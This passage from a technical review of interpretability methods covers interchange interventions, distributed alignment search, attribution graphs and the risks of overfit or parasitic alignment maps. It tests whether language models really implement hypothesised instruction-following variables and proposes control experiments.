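Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the boundary models and 0.60 for the other two, so the gap between the models is wider than the raw scores show. The lower-boundary model scored higher than Alpaca's own accuracy. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap can occasionally put the network in a better state than its ordinary run did.

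The boundary variables appeared most clearly around layer 10 of 32, at a position just after the amount. Scores dropped over the next four positions and rose again at the last position of the prompt in later layers. This suggests that attention copied the variables directly to the position where Alpaca produces its answer. Each variable occupied 5 to 10 percent of the activation, or about 200 to 400 dimensions. That is far more than a yes-or-no variable needs, so it is worth testing whether these subspaces also split into parts, as BERT's did.

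Wu and colleagues call the midpoint and range models inaccurate. We think this is too strong. Both variables depend only on the instruction, which comes before the amount, but the search covered only positions from the amount onwards, apart from one control token. Before the first layer, swapping the tokens that state the range is the same as editing the prompt, so the range model must do about as well there as Alpaca does on the task. The low score shows that the search found no later position from which the range could be swapped cleanly. The network might well read the range from the instruction and then compute the two comparisons, and a causal model could contain both steps.

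The subspaces carried over well to changed prompts. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation on prompts with the range 5.49 to 8.49, where the IIA was 0.94, and the same rotation gave 0.95 on prompts with the range 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 0.83 both with irrelevant text in front of the instruction and with "True" or "False" as the answers instead of yes or no. Alpaca's accuracy was 84 percent in both cases. With the new answer words, the scores fell mainly in the last few layers at the final position, where we would expect the network to select the output word.

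On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the best IIA was 0.71, and high scores appeared in much the same locations. Wu and colleagues think this suggests that the network used the same mechanism and narrowly missed the right answer. They also ran the search on a network with random weights. IIA reached up to 0.69 at some positions but fell to zero when they changed the prompts, so transfer tests help guard against matches that the search itself creates.

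This is a 2023 result for one model and one task. Later benchmark results support using DAS on newer models, but they do not include the comparison of an amount with a range. Muratore and Mathis also caution that more than one subspace may pass an interchange test.

### Which methods recover known variables

In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four alternatives. The crudest swaps the whole activation. The other three divide the activation into neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or features from a sparse autoencoder, then learn which of these parts to swap. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set.

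The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. Each entry gives the average IIA across layers, with the best layer's IIA in brackets. "Position" is the place of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

| Task and variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Sparse features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions, position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
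| Science questions, position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Addition, carried digit | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| City facts, continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City facts, country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |

DAS had the best average in every row and in almost every other test in the benchmark. This is expected because it is the only one of these methods that uses the high-level model's answers to construct the directions themselves. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper reference point for methods without that information. Sparse features did no better overall than plain neurons, although training a sparse autoencoder takes far more effort.

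The city task resembles an instruction applied to an input, because the prompt names a city and asks for one of its attributes, such as its continent, country or language. Swapping the continent variable should change the answer when the question is about the continent but not when it is about the language. Swapping the whole activation changes all the attributes, which explains why that method scores low.

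The carried digit was hard to find. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, scored 31 percent with DAS, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance level. Llama did better, possibly because it reads a two-digit number as one token, whereas Gemma reads each digit separately. The networks may not use a carried digit, or they may represent it in a way that no rotation can isolate. Published versions of MIB give different figures for addition. Muratore and Mathis reproduced the figures used here from the released code.

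### A list of answers in place of an algorithm

DAS needs a high-level model that can be run on every pair of prompts. Writing one is easy for a question about a price range but much harder for a science question, where no short algorithm gives the answer. Muratore and Mathis's method, Programmable Semantic Interventions, needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for which one the network should give after a swap. For a multiple-choice question, the list is the four labels in order, and the rule is that the network should answer the base prompt with the label in the same position as the source prompt's answer.

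The method takes everything else from the network. If the network gives label C a probability of 0.70 and the other three labels 0.05 each, C's share of the four labels' total probability is 0.70/0.85, or 82 percent. Training looks for a subspace where the swap gives each of the four positions the same share in the base prompt as it had in the source prompt. The targets therefore include the network's uncertainty and mistakes.

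On the MIB tasks, the method performed about as well as DAS when both had the same data and amount of training. It did worse than DAS on the city facts, where the network spread its probability over many answers. In a closer look at the colour questions, carefully matched pairs with known answers gave an IIA of 91.4 percent. Random pairs drawn from all 383 suitable prompts, with targets read from the network, gave 90.8 percent, but the score fell to 84.2 percent when the random pairs came from only 108 prompts. In this experiment, the variety of source prompts mattered more than careful matching.

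Muratore and Mathis used science questions to test whether a subspace carries the answer the network computed or the correct answer. They looked at pairs in which Gemma had answered the source question wrongly. After the swap, Gemma gave that same wrong answer on the base prompt in 85.9 percent of cases with their method, compared with 72.1 percent with a subspace trained on the correct answers. A subspace trained only on correct answers may therefore fit the task better than it fits the network.

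They also changed the option labels without retraining. With lowercase letters, every learned subspace worked on all pairs. When the base prompt labelled its options with digits, only 45 to 49 percent of swaps succeeded, although Gemma answered 95 percent of such questions correctly. Gemma apparently reached the answer another way when the labels were digits, so a causal model that fits one answer format can fail in another.

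Because the researcher fixes the list of answers in advance, the method can also learn to write a requested answer into the subspace without a source prompt. This worked for 94.8 percent of requests on the colour questions but only 63.7 percent on addition, where chance is 50 percent. The main limitation is that the list, though easy to write for four labels, would be hard to write for an instruction such as "be diplomatic", which allows countless acceptable answers.

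### Following a variable from step to step

The studies above mostly test one or two variables at a time. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests a longer chain of variables in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contains a short story in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one character believes a container holds.

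Prakash and colleagues propose that the network marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. It keeps one copy of these marks beside the drink as an address and another at the end of the prompt as a pointer. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and retrieves what is stored there, a process they call a lookback.

To find the pointer, they used a base story that mentioned beer and then coffee, where the right answer was coffee. The source story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so that its answer, tea, came first. They swapped the activation at the last position, one layer at a time. Swaps between layers 34 and 52 made the network output "beer", the first drink in the base story. Swaps after layer 56 made it output "tea". "Beer" is the answer to neither prompt, so the activation in layers 34 to 52 must have carried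 a reference to the first drink rather than the drink itself. The network apparently retrieved the drink between layers 52 and 56.

Each of these experiments used 80 stories that the network answered correctly, and the researchers also ran the experiments on models with 14 billion and 405 billion parameters. But the stories had only two characters, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position works less well in longer lists.

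A related experiment is relevant to locating instructions. Some stories included a sentence saying whether one character could see what the other did. Swapping the activations at this sentence changed the model's answer when done between layers 10 and 23, and swapping those at the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both were swapped together. Prakash and colleagues explain that the sentence held an address and the later tokens held the matching pointer, so replacing only one broke the match.

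The same thing could happen with an instruction. If the network uses a lookback, swapping the keyword alone, as Pola and Balasubramanian did, can stop having an effect while later layers are still reading from the keyword's position. The lookback study does not show whether this happens with instructions, because its main experiments changed the story and the question but kept the general task instruction the same.

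### Graphs built from sparse features

All the methods above begin with a hypothesis, so they can miss a variable that nobody thought of. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, start from the network instead and build what they call an attribution graph, which shows the steps that lead to a single answer.

The neurons in the MLPs are hard to interpret, so researchers train a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A penalty during training keeps most features inactive on any given token. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

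Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model that behaves only roughly like the original. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts. The set left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 percent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

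To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model with an error term:

$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell}$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the real output of the MLP at layer *ℓ*, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the features' reconstruction of it, and $e^{\ell}$ is the difference between them on this prompt. The corrected model also keeps the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. It reproduces every output on that prompt exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with arrows going out and none coming in. If much of an answer's score comes from them, the graph leaves that part unexplained.

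The effect of one feature on the next is linear when attention is held fixed. An arrow's strength is the earlier feature's activity times a fixed weight, and the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its input. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the weaker parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

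In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to "DAG". The researchers must test such graphs on the original network, because the replacement model might reach the same answer in a different way. They do this by strengthening or weakening features in the original network, and report that the results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

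Anthropic has since released the tools as an open-source library. It computes the graphs for models that have trained transcoders and lets researchers set features to chosen values, according to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page.

### What fixed attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what an attention head copied from earlier positions, but it takes the head's attention weights as given and doesn't explain why the head attended to those positions. When an instruction works mainly by changing where the head attends, the graph leaves out the most important step.

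Suppose a prompt says "return the fruit" and then lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange". The instruction may work by making an attention head attend to "orange" instead of "sigma". A graph built with the attention weights held fixed would show an arrow from "orange" to the answer but might show none from "return the fruit", even though changing that phrase would change the answer. So a missing arrow in such a graph is not evidence that an instruction has no effect.

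Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, acknowledge that this gap made the graphs useless for many prompts. Their remedy starts from the score that a head computes before it assigns weights. The score depends on the activation at the position that is looking for information, $x_q$, and the activation at the position it might read, $x_k$. If each activation is a sum of features, the score splits into pairs:

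$$x_q^{\top} W x_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, c_j\, \big(v_i^{\top} W v_j\big)$$

Here *W* is a matrix specific to the head, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are feature directions, and $a_i$ and $c_j$ are the features' strengths at the two positions. The full formula also has bias and error terms. A large term for a pair of features shows that the feature at one position made the head attend to the feature at the other.

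The researchers applied this analysis to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small). The earlier graph had shown that features for "small" led to features for "large", but not why. The new analysis found that a limited set of attention heads was responsible for this step, and that features for "opposite" at the reading position helped direct them. When the researchers suppressed those features, "large" became much less likely, and the network began to predict synonyms of "small". In this prompt, the word that specifies the operation acts through attention, which the original graphs could not show.

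For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the analysis found heads that attend to options carrying a "correct answer" feature. The causal model in MIB takes the position of the correct option as given and leaves out how the network finds it. Researchers can use a discovered graph to form a hypothesis about that step, although MIB studied other models.

The method explains the attention score for only one position at a time, but attention weights depend on competition between positions, and researchers have to look for the important competitors by hand. In these examples, it also left out the effect of word order. In another example, Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3 to 10 percent of all heads to change the answer. They suspect that other heads compensated for the altered ones, as in the Hydra effect, because they had to alter fewer than half as many when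 they held the remaining attention patterns fixed.

An attribution graph also describes only one prompt, while a causal model of an instruction has to hold for many. We think the two approaches work best in sequence. The French example suggests a high-level variable for "give the opposite" that determines what the heads retrieve. A researcher could then use DAS to look for that variable across many adjectives and phrasings, and test whether swapping its value makes the model give an antonym when asked for a synonym.

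## Checking that a match means something

Distributed alignment search (DAS) fits its alignment map to the high-level model's predictions, so a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may reflect the map's flexibility more than how the network works. With a flexible enough map, almost any high-level model will fit the network. Even rotations, the simple maps that DAS uses, can combine parts of the network that are normally unrelated.

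### Any algorithm fits under an unrestricted map

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require rotations. A researcher could transform the activation with any function that has an inverse, including one that bends activation space, then swap some coordinates and apply the inverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if nothing restricts this function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five conditions:

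1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one after another. This holds for text, because every prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
2. Each layer keeps all the information about the input, so two different prompts never produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, leaving rounding aside.
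3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that leads to it. Some networks may be unable to produce certain tokens whatever their activations, but this seems to be rare in practice.
4. The algorithm fits into the network in the right order. Each high-level variable needs a place that comes after the places of its causes, and every layer needs at least one number left over. An algorithm with 40 steps in sequence would not fit into a 32-layer network.
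5. The network solves the task. Otherwise the network and the algorithm would disagree before anyone swapped anything.

A language model that answers its prompts correctly probably comes close to meeting all five. In the letter task, the operation model and the finished-answer model both give the right letter on every ordinary prompt. The theorem therefore guarantees one map under which the network passes every swap of the operation, and another under which it passes every swap of the finished answer, so a perfect IIA would give no reason to prefer either model.

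### How the proof works

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Suppose the base prompt asks for the first letter of "moonlight", the source prompt asks for the last letter of "garden", and the variable to swap is the operation.

1. There are only countably many prompts, and each has its own activation *h*. There are uncountably many real numbers, so the map $\phi$ can give each activation a different number in every coordinate *i*:

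$$\phi_i(h) \neq \phi_i(h') \quad \text{whenever } h \neq h'$$

2. Any one coordinate now identifies the whole prompt. The researcher assigns one coordinate to the operation and translates its number as "last" if it belongs to a prompt that asks for a last letter.
3. The swap puts the "garden" prompt's number into this coordinate and leaves the others alone. One coordinate now identifies the "garden" prompt and the rest identify the "moonlight" prompt. No prompt produces this mixture, so the map is still free to assign it to any unused activation.
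4. The operation model predicts t, the last letter of "moonlight". Some activation at this layer leads to t, and very small changes to it still lead to t, so there are uncountably many to choose from. The map assigns the mixture to one of them.
5. The same construction covers every other mixture and then the next layer. The leftover coordinate in each layer preserves the information that later layers need.

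The finished map is a lookup table of the high-level model's answers to every possible swap, and the network only turns the chosen activation into a token. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

The proof uses a layer's activations at all positions together, whereas most experiments swap the activation at one position. We think this gives experiments on instructions some protection against lookup tables. If the instruction comes first, a map that acts only on the activation at its last token would have to use the same replacement for every word, so it couldn't insert the answer letter itself. A lookup table is still possible at the last position of the prompt.

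### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the activation unchanged and picks out individual neurons. The next is linear, as in DAS. The most flexible is a reversible residual network, a small neural network whose computation can be undone exactly. Adding layers or making them wider makes this network more powerful.

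They first used the task with two pairs of shapes and a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the IIA for the algorithm that checks both pairs dropped sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. The earlier finding that the two checks are present in the first layer but not the third therefore depends on the kind of map.

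Flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. One algorithm copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from it, and its IIA stayed around 50 percent with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small, because further tests suggested that the network does encode the first object.

The results are more worrying for networks that can't do the task. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 percent on a version of the small network with random weights, where chance is about 50 percent. Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned.

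Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task in training. No model could do it before training, when its weights were random, yet the nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100 percent on these untrained models at every size. The maps did slightly worse on the two smaller models after training, possibly because training had made the relevant information harder to extract.

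Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, so its score did not show whether the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. The linear map approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

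These random models do not meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the theorem does not directly explain their scores, but the explanation is probably similar. A random network still carries the names and their order forward, and a powerful map can compute the right name and insert an activation that produces it. The swap has no effect only when base and source are the same prompt, so on every other pair a network that usually answers wrongly can still give the predicted answer.

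An IIA well above the network's own accuracy is therefore a warning sign. Sutter and colleagues observed this even with some linear maps, and suggested that the map may have learned part of the task. The same could be true of the price-range experiment, where the best IIA was higher than Alpaca's accuracy. Wu and colleagues attributed this to swaps that happened to help the network, but we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

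These results lead to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to limit that complexity.

### Which maps should count

The most common reply is to use only linear maps. The Pythia results partly support this, since the linear map's score followed what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues say they also lean towards the linear view because of this pattern, but that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument.

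How much this restriction matters depends on how often language models encode variables nonlinearly, and researchers disagree about that. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some variables need several dimensions. A circle is not necessarily a problem for DAS, because it lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate a plane. The clearest nonlinear example they mention comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

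A second reply is to require that the map work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the IIA was low. We would expect this from a map that inserts finished names, because it can't insert a name that wasn't in its training data. But the same kind of map had scored 100 percent on a held-out test set that was not restricted to new names. Testing on randomly held-out prompts is therefore too weak. The held-out prompts have to differ from the training prompts in a way that prevents a map from succeeding by memorisation.

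Researchers could also rule out maps on theoretical grounds. The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the search for alignment maps is currently essentially unconstrained, and that linguistic theory can supply explicit, falsifiable limits. Its case studies cover the sounds and forms of words. For instructions, such a limit might be that "last letter" and "final letter" must translate to the same value. Limits like this are good requirements where a theory exists, but we don't know of a theory for instructions such as "be diplomatic" that is as developed as the linguistic ones.

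Geiger, Harding and Icard question whether the theorem is a problem. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some invertible change of variables, where the researcher states which changes are allowed. They are willing to allow any change because even a contrived map gives its user full control. With such a map, every swap in the high-level model has a counterpart in the network with the predicted effect, and swaps of different variables do not interfere with each other.

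In one of their examples, a circuit solves the task with two pairs of shapes. One part, *D*₁, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. Another part, *D*₂, computes the final answer from all four shapes in a single step, and nothing checks the second pair separately. Yet we can define a new variable that is true when *D*₁ and *D*₂ agree, and by the rules of the task, it is true exactly when the second pair matches. Their position therefore commits them to saying that, after this change of variables, the circuit implements the procedure that checks each pair and compares the results.

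To set "the first pair matches" to false, the experimenter has to set *D*₁ to false and rewrite the rule for *D*₂ so that it returns the opposite of whether the second pair matches. Most people would say this changes the circuit into a different one. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit is an implementation but deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. A good explanation should help predict what the system will do on untested inputs and after further training.

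They illustrate this with a child who has learned the pairs task on shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also manage pairs of arrows, if able to tell up from down. An algorithm that matches the child's answers only on shapes and faces would give no reason to expect this. They also cite work on the price-range task where variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the price was in Turkish lira.

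We find this division useful, but Geiger, Harding and Icard are only partly right that even multi-layered reversible networks failed to learn the maps that the theorem promises. The networks failed for the algorithm that copies the first object, but they learned maps that were close to perfect for the algorithms with equality checks. Contrived maps are therefore a practical danger as well as a theoretical one. The stricter standard is the relevant one for claims about how a model follows instructions, because people want such claims to hold for instructions and inputs that the experiment didn't include.

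### Parasite features

Using only linear maps does not solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can pass the interchange test by connecting two unrelated directions in activation space. One is a discriminative direction, which separates prompts that have some property from those that don't. The other is a steering direction, which changes the answer when activations are pushed along it.

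They begin by imagining a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. They add a neuron that is negative for a masculine subject and positive for a feminine one. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before. A researcher then proposes an absurd high-level model in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

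Some invented numbers show how this model can pass. Write an activation as (gender, number). The prompt "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1), "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1), and the network predicts "are" if the second number is above zero. Both prompts therefore lead to "is". When a researcher swaps a single coordinate after a linear map, the new activation is

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w$$

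where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, *r* is the direction along which the swap measures their difference, and *w* is the direction along which it changes the base. A rotation forces *r* and *w* to be the same.

Let both be the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. With the man as base and the woman as source, the difference is (6, 0) and the swap adds (3, 3). The result is (0, 2), so the network now predicts "are". With the woman as base and the man as source, the result is (0, −4), so the network predicts "is". A swap between two prompts with the same gender adds nothing. The absurd model predicts all of this correctly, although gender never affects the verb when no swap is made.

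The general theorem in *Parasite Features* has three conditions. There has to be a discriminative direction, there has to be a steering direction, and the prompts have to be far enough apart. The third condition comes from a single number *c*, which is how far the swap moves the activation along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. A suitable map exists if some *c* satisfies

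$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} < c < \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}$$

On the left, $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$ is the smallest distance between the two classes of prompts, and a push of size $\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$ is sure to change any prompt's answer. If *c* is above this limit, a swap between classes always works. On the right, $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference within a class, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance from any prompt to the point where its answer might change. If *c* is below this limit, a swap within a class never changes the answer.

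The condition is easy to meet when the classes form tight clusters. Suppose the classes are at least 5.6 apart, and prompts within a class differ by at most 0.4. Suppose also that a push of 1.7 always changes the answer, and every prompt is at least 0.5 from a change. Then any *c* between about 0.30 and 1.25 meets the condition. With a rotation, *c* can't be chosen freely, and it can't exceed one half if the two directions are perpendicular. *Parasite Features* proves a separate theorem for rotations, which requires the classes to be further apart.

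### Gender, plural verbs and the carried digit

Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested the absurd agreement model on Pythia 1B. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. They used both rotations and a slightly richer kind of map, which rotates the activation and then stretches it within a plane. The richer map made gender control the verb's number across many layers, and more strongly than a rotation did.

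The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap raised the probability of the intended verb relative to the other. The richer map scored 4.3 (a factor of about 74) on the real relation between the subject's number and the verb's. On the absurd relation, its best score in Qwen2 1.5B was 2.83 (about 17), while the best rotation scored 2.03 (about 8). In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation scored 2.53 (about 13) and the best richer map 2.46 (about 12). Ordinary DAS can thus find a sizeable effect for a relation that the network almost certainly doesn't use.

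This result is harmless in itself because nobody would propose that gender controls plural verbs. The carried digit in addition is a more serious case because researchers have proposed that models use it. Rotations had given only a weak match for it in Llama 3.1 8B, as the MIB benchmark also showed. With the richer map at layer 20, swapping the carry changed the sum by 10, as predicted, on at least 96.6 percent of test pairs.

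Three further checks suggest that this match is parasitic:

- The same kind of map could use the carry to change the sum by any number from 1 to 9, again with at least 96.6 percent success. An adding network has no reason to contain a variable that adds 7 when there is a carry.
- Removing the two directions from the activation lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12 percent on average. About 45 percent of pairs of final digits produce a carry, so we would expect a much larger drop if the network relied on these directions, unless other parts compensated.
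- When the researchers moved prompts to different points in the learned plane, the answer stayed the same at the points where ordinary prompts lie, whether or not those prompts involved a carry. It changed only at points off to the side.

In the last check, swapping both coordinates of the plane would move a prompt from one class's cluster to the other's and leave the answer unchanged. Swapping one coordinate moves the prompt outside both clusters and changes the answer. In the real case of number agreement, ordinary singular and plural prompts lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. We think this gives a test that takes little compute. If swapping one coordinate changes the answer but swapping both does not, the effect depends on a combination of coordinate values that the network doesn't normally produce.

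None of this proves that Llama has no carry variable, since the network might represent one nonlinearly. The argument also relies on the two directions being "causally independent", a term *Parasite Features* defines only informally. Independence is easy to accept for gender and verb number, but an instruction and an answer are related, so it would be much harder to decide whether a map reflects their existing connection or creates a new one.

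Testing on new words catches maps that memorise names, but it can miss a parasite that joins two general directions, because such a map can work on any word with the right topic. In another experiment, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The richer map made the noun's topic, food or entertainment, control the classification. On nouns and adjectives that never appeared in training, it made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other.

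### The dispute over subspace illusions

The idea of parasite features continues an argument that began in 2024. According to *Parasite Features*, Makelov and colleagues described swaps that combine two directions. One separates the prompts but has no effect on the answer. The other is "dormant", which means it stays inactive on ordinary prompts but would change the answer if activated. They called the result an interpretability illusion. In their view, such a swap misrepresents the network because part of it lies in the null space, the set of directions that later layers ignore.

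In a reply the same year, Wu and colleagues argued that using the null space is not a fault in itself. An invented example supports them. Suppose an earlier layer writes a variable into the first of two neurons, and a later layer reads only their sum. Changes along (1, −1) leave the sum the same, so that direction is in the null space. The variable's direction, (1, 0), is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so part of it lies in the null space. But swapping the first neuron's value is still the right intervention, because the network stores the variable there.

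We think both sides have a point, and that researchers can separate the cases another way. They can split the learned direction into a part that changes the answer and a part that does not, then check whether the first part also differs between ordinary prompts with different values of the variable. It does in the example with two neurons, but not in the illusion. In the gender example, the number coordinate is −1 for both the man and the woman, so the swap creates a difference that the two prompts never had.

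*Parasite Features* treats the illusions as a special case of its theory. In the general case, the discriminative direction may lie outside the null space and carry real information that the network uses for something else. The steering direction may also be active on ordinary inputs rather than dormant, as the number direction is for plural subjects. This makes parasites harder to detect than the original illusions.

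### Activations that no prompt produces

A swap combines parts of two activations, and the network may never produce that combination on its own. In the gender example, the rotation gave (0, 2), but every ordinary prompt has a gender value of −3 or 3. The later layers are then processing a state that never occurred in training, so their output may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. The proof that any algorithm fits depends entirely on such states, because it maps each impossible combination to whatever activation gives the desired answer.

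Grant and colleagues (2025) call these states divergent representations, and *Parasite Features* also discusses their work. Some divergent representations are harmless because the abnormal part lies in directions that later layers ignore. Others are harmful because they activate pathways that stay inactive on ordinary prompts. An abnormal activation is therefore a reason to examine a result more closely, but it doesn't refute the result.

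The simplest way to check whether swaps produce abnormal activations is to compare the swapped activations with those from a few thousand ordinary prompts, collected at the same layer and position. Total distance is a poor measure. If an activation has a length of 100 and the swap adds 3 in a perpendicular direction, the length rises only to about 100.04. But if ordinary prompts vary by 0.1 in that direction, the change is 30 times the normal variation. Researchers should therefore divide the change in each direction by the ordinary spread in that direction. They can also train a classifier to tell swapped activations from ordinary ones. If it does much better than chance on new examples, the swapped activations fall outside the normal range in some way.

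Tasks with instructions often allow a more direct check, because the researcher can run the prompt that the swap is meant to reproduce. For example, swapping the operation from "last letter of garden" into "first letter of moonlight" should put the network in the same state as running "last letter of moonlight". The swapped activation and those in later layers should be closer to the activations from that run than to those from the original base prompt. This test is stricter than comparing answers, because many different activations lead to the letter "t".

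Checking that activations look normal is not enough either. In the gender example, a linear map that isn't a rotation could copy the source's gender and add a third of the gender difference to the number coordinate. With the man as base and the woman as source, this gives (3, 1). That might be the activation for "The women next to the counter", in which case it would pass any test for abnormality. It would still be the wrong state, because neither prompt has a plural subject.

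### Five controls

The following controls test whether a score depends on the network's own mechanism. We would run them in this order and keep the layers, positions, kind of map and amount of training the same, except where a control changes them.

1. *Random network.* Train a new map on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If it scores about as well as the map for the trained network, the map is doing the work. Saved copies from different stages of training are even more informative, because the score should rise when the network learns the task.

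2. *Shuffled labels.* Give the variable arbitrary values and train a new map to match them. In the letter task, each wording of the instruction could get the value "first" or "last" by the toss of a coin and keep it throughout. A high score on these values shows that the map can memorise individual wordings. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers developed this control for probes and have since applied it to causal abstraction.

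3. *Unseen vocabulary.* Test on words, names and phrasings that were absent from training. The answers should be new as well, because a map can memorise outputs. In the letter task, this means leaving out every training pair whose prompts or predicted answer involve certain letters, then testing on those letters.

4. *Simpler map.* Repeat the search with single neurons, then with rotations that swap one coordinate, and only then with larger subspaces or nonlinear maps, and report all the scores. If only the most complex map works, the network may encode the variable in a complicated way, or the map may be computing it. The first three controls then have to decide between these, and they need to use that same complex map.

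5. *Unrelated variable.* Train the same kind of map on a relation that the network has no reason to use. For the letter task, the high-level model could say that a word for an animal calls for its first letter and a word for a plant calls for its last, whatever the instruction asks. The operation could also control something absurd, such as whether the answer moves three places along the alphabet. If these relations score as high as the real one, the original score is not evidence that the network applies the instruction to the word.

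## Scoring a causal model and comparing rivals

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.85 means that the high-level model's prediction matched the transformer's output on 85 percent of the tested swaps. Even if the controls show that the alignment map did not create the match, the high-level model could be nearly right for every input, exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others, or wrong in a way that the chosen pairs rarely reveal.

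### What an IIA of 0.85 can mean

Whether 0.85 is a good score depends partly on how often guessing would succeed and partly on the network's own accuracy. Guessing between yes and no gives 0.50, while guessing one of 26 letters gives about 0.04. If the network solves 86 percent of ordinary prompts, we would not expect much more than 0.85 after a swap. If it solves 99 percent, roughly one swap in seven fails for a reason other than the network's ordinary mistakes.

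The mix of prompt pairs can matter more than either. In the letter task, swapping the operation should not change the answer when both prompts ask for the same operation. The table shows two hypothetical tests of 1,000 pairs each, on a network that solves 98 percent of ordinary prompts.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that should change the answer | 500 | 200 |
| Success on those swaps | 74% | 41% |
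| Success on the other swaps | 96% | 96% |
| IIA | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| IIA of an activation with no effect | 0.49 | 0.78 |

In test B, the network fails most of the swaps that should change its answer, and an activation that does nothing would score only 7 points lower. A researcher could run test B by accident, because if 89 percent of the prompts ask for the first letter, two prompts drawn at random ask for the same operation about 80 percent of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting separate success rates for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that shouldn't.

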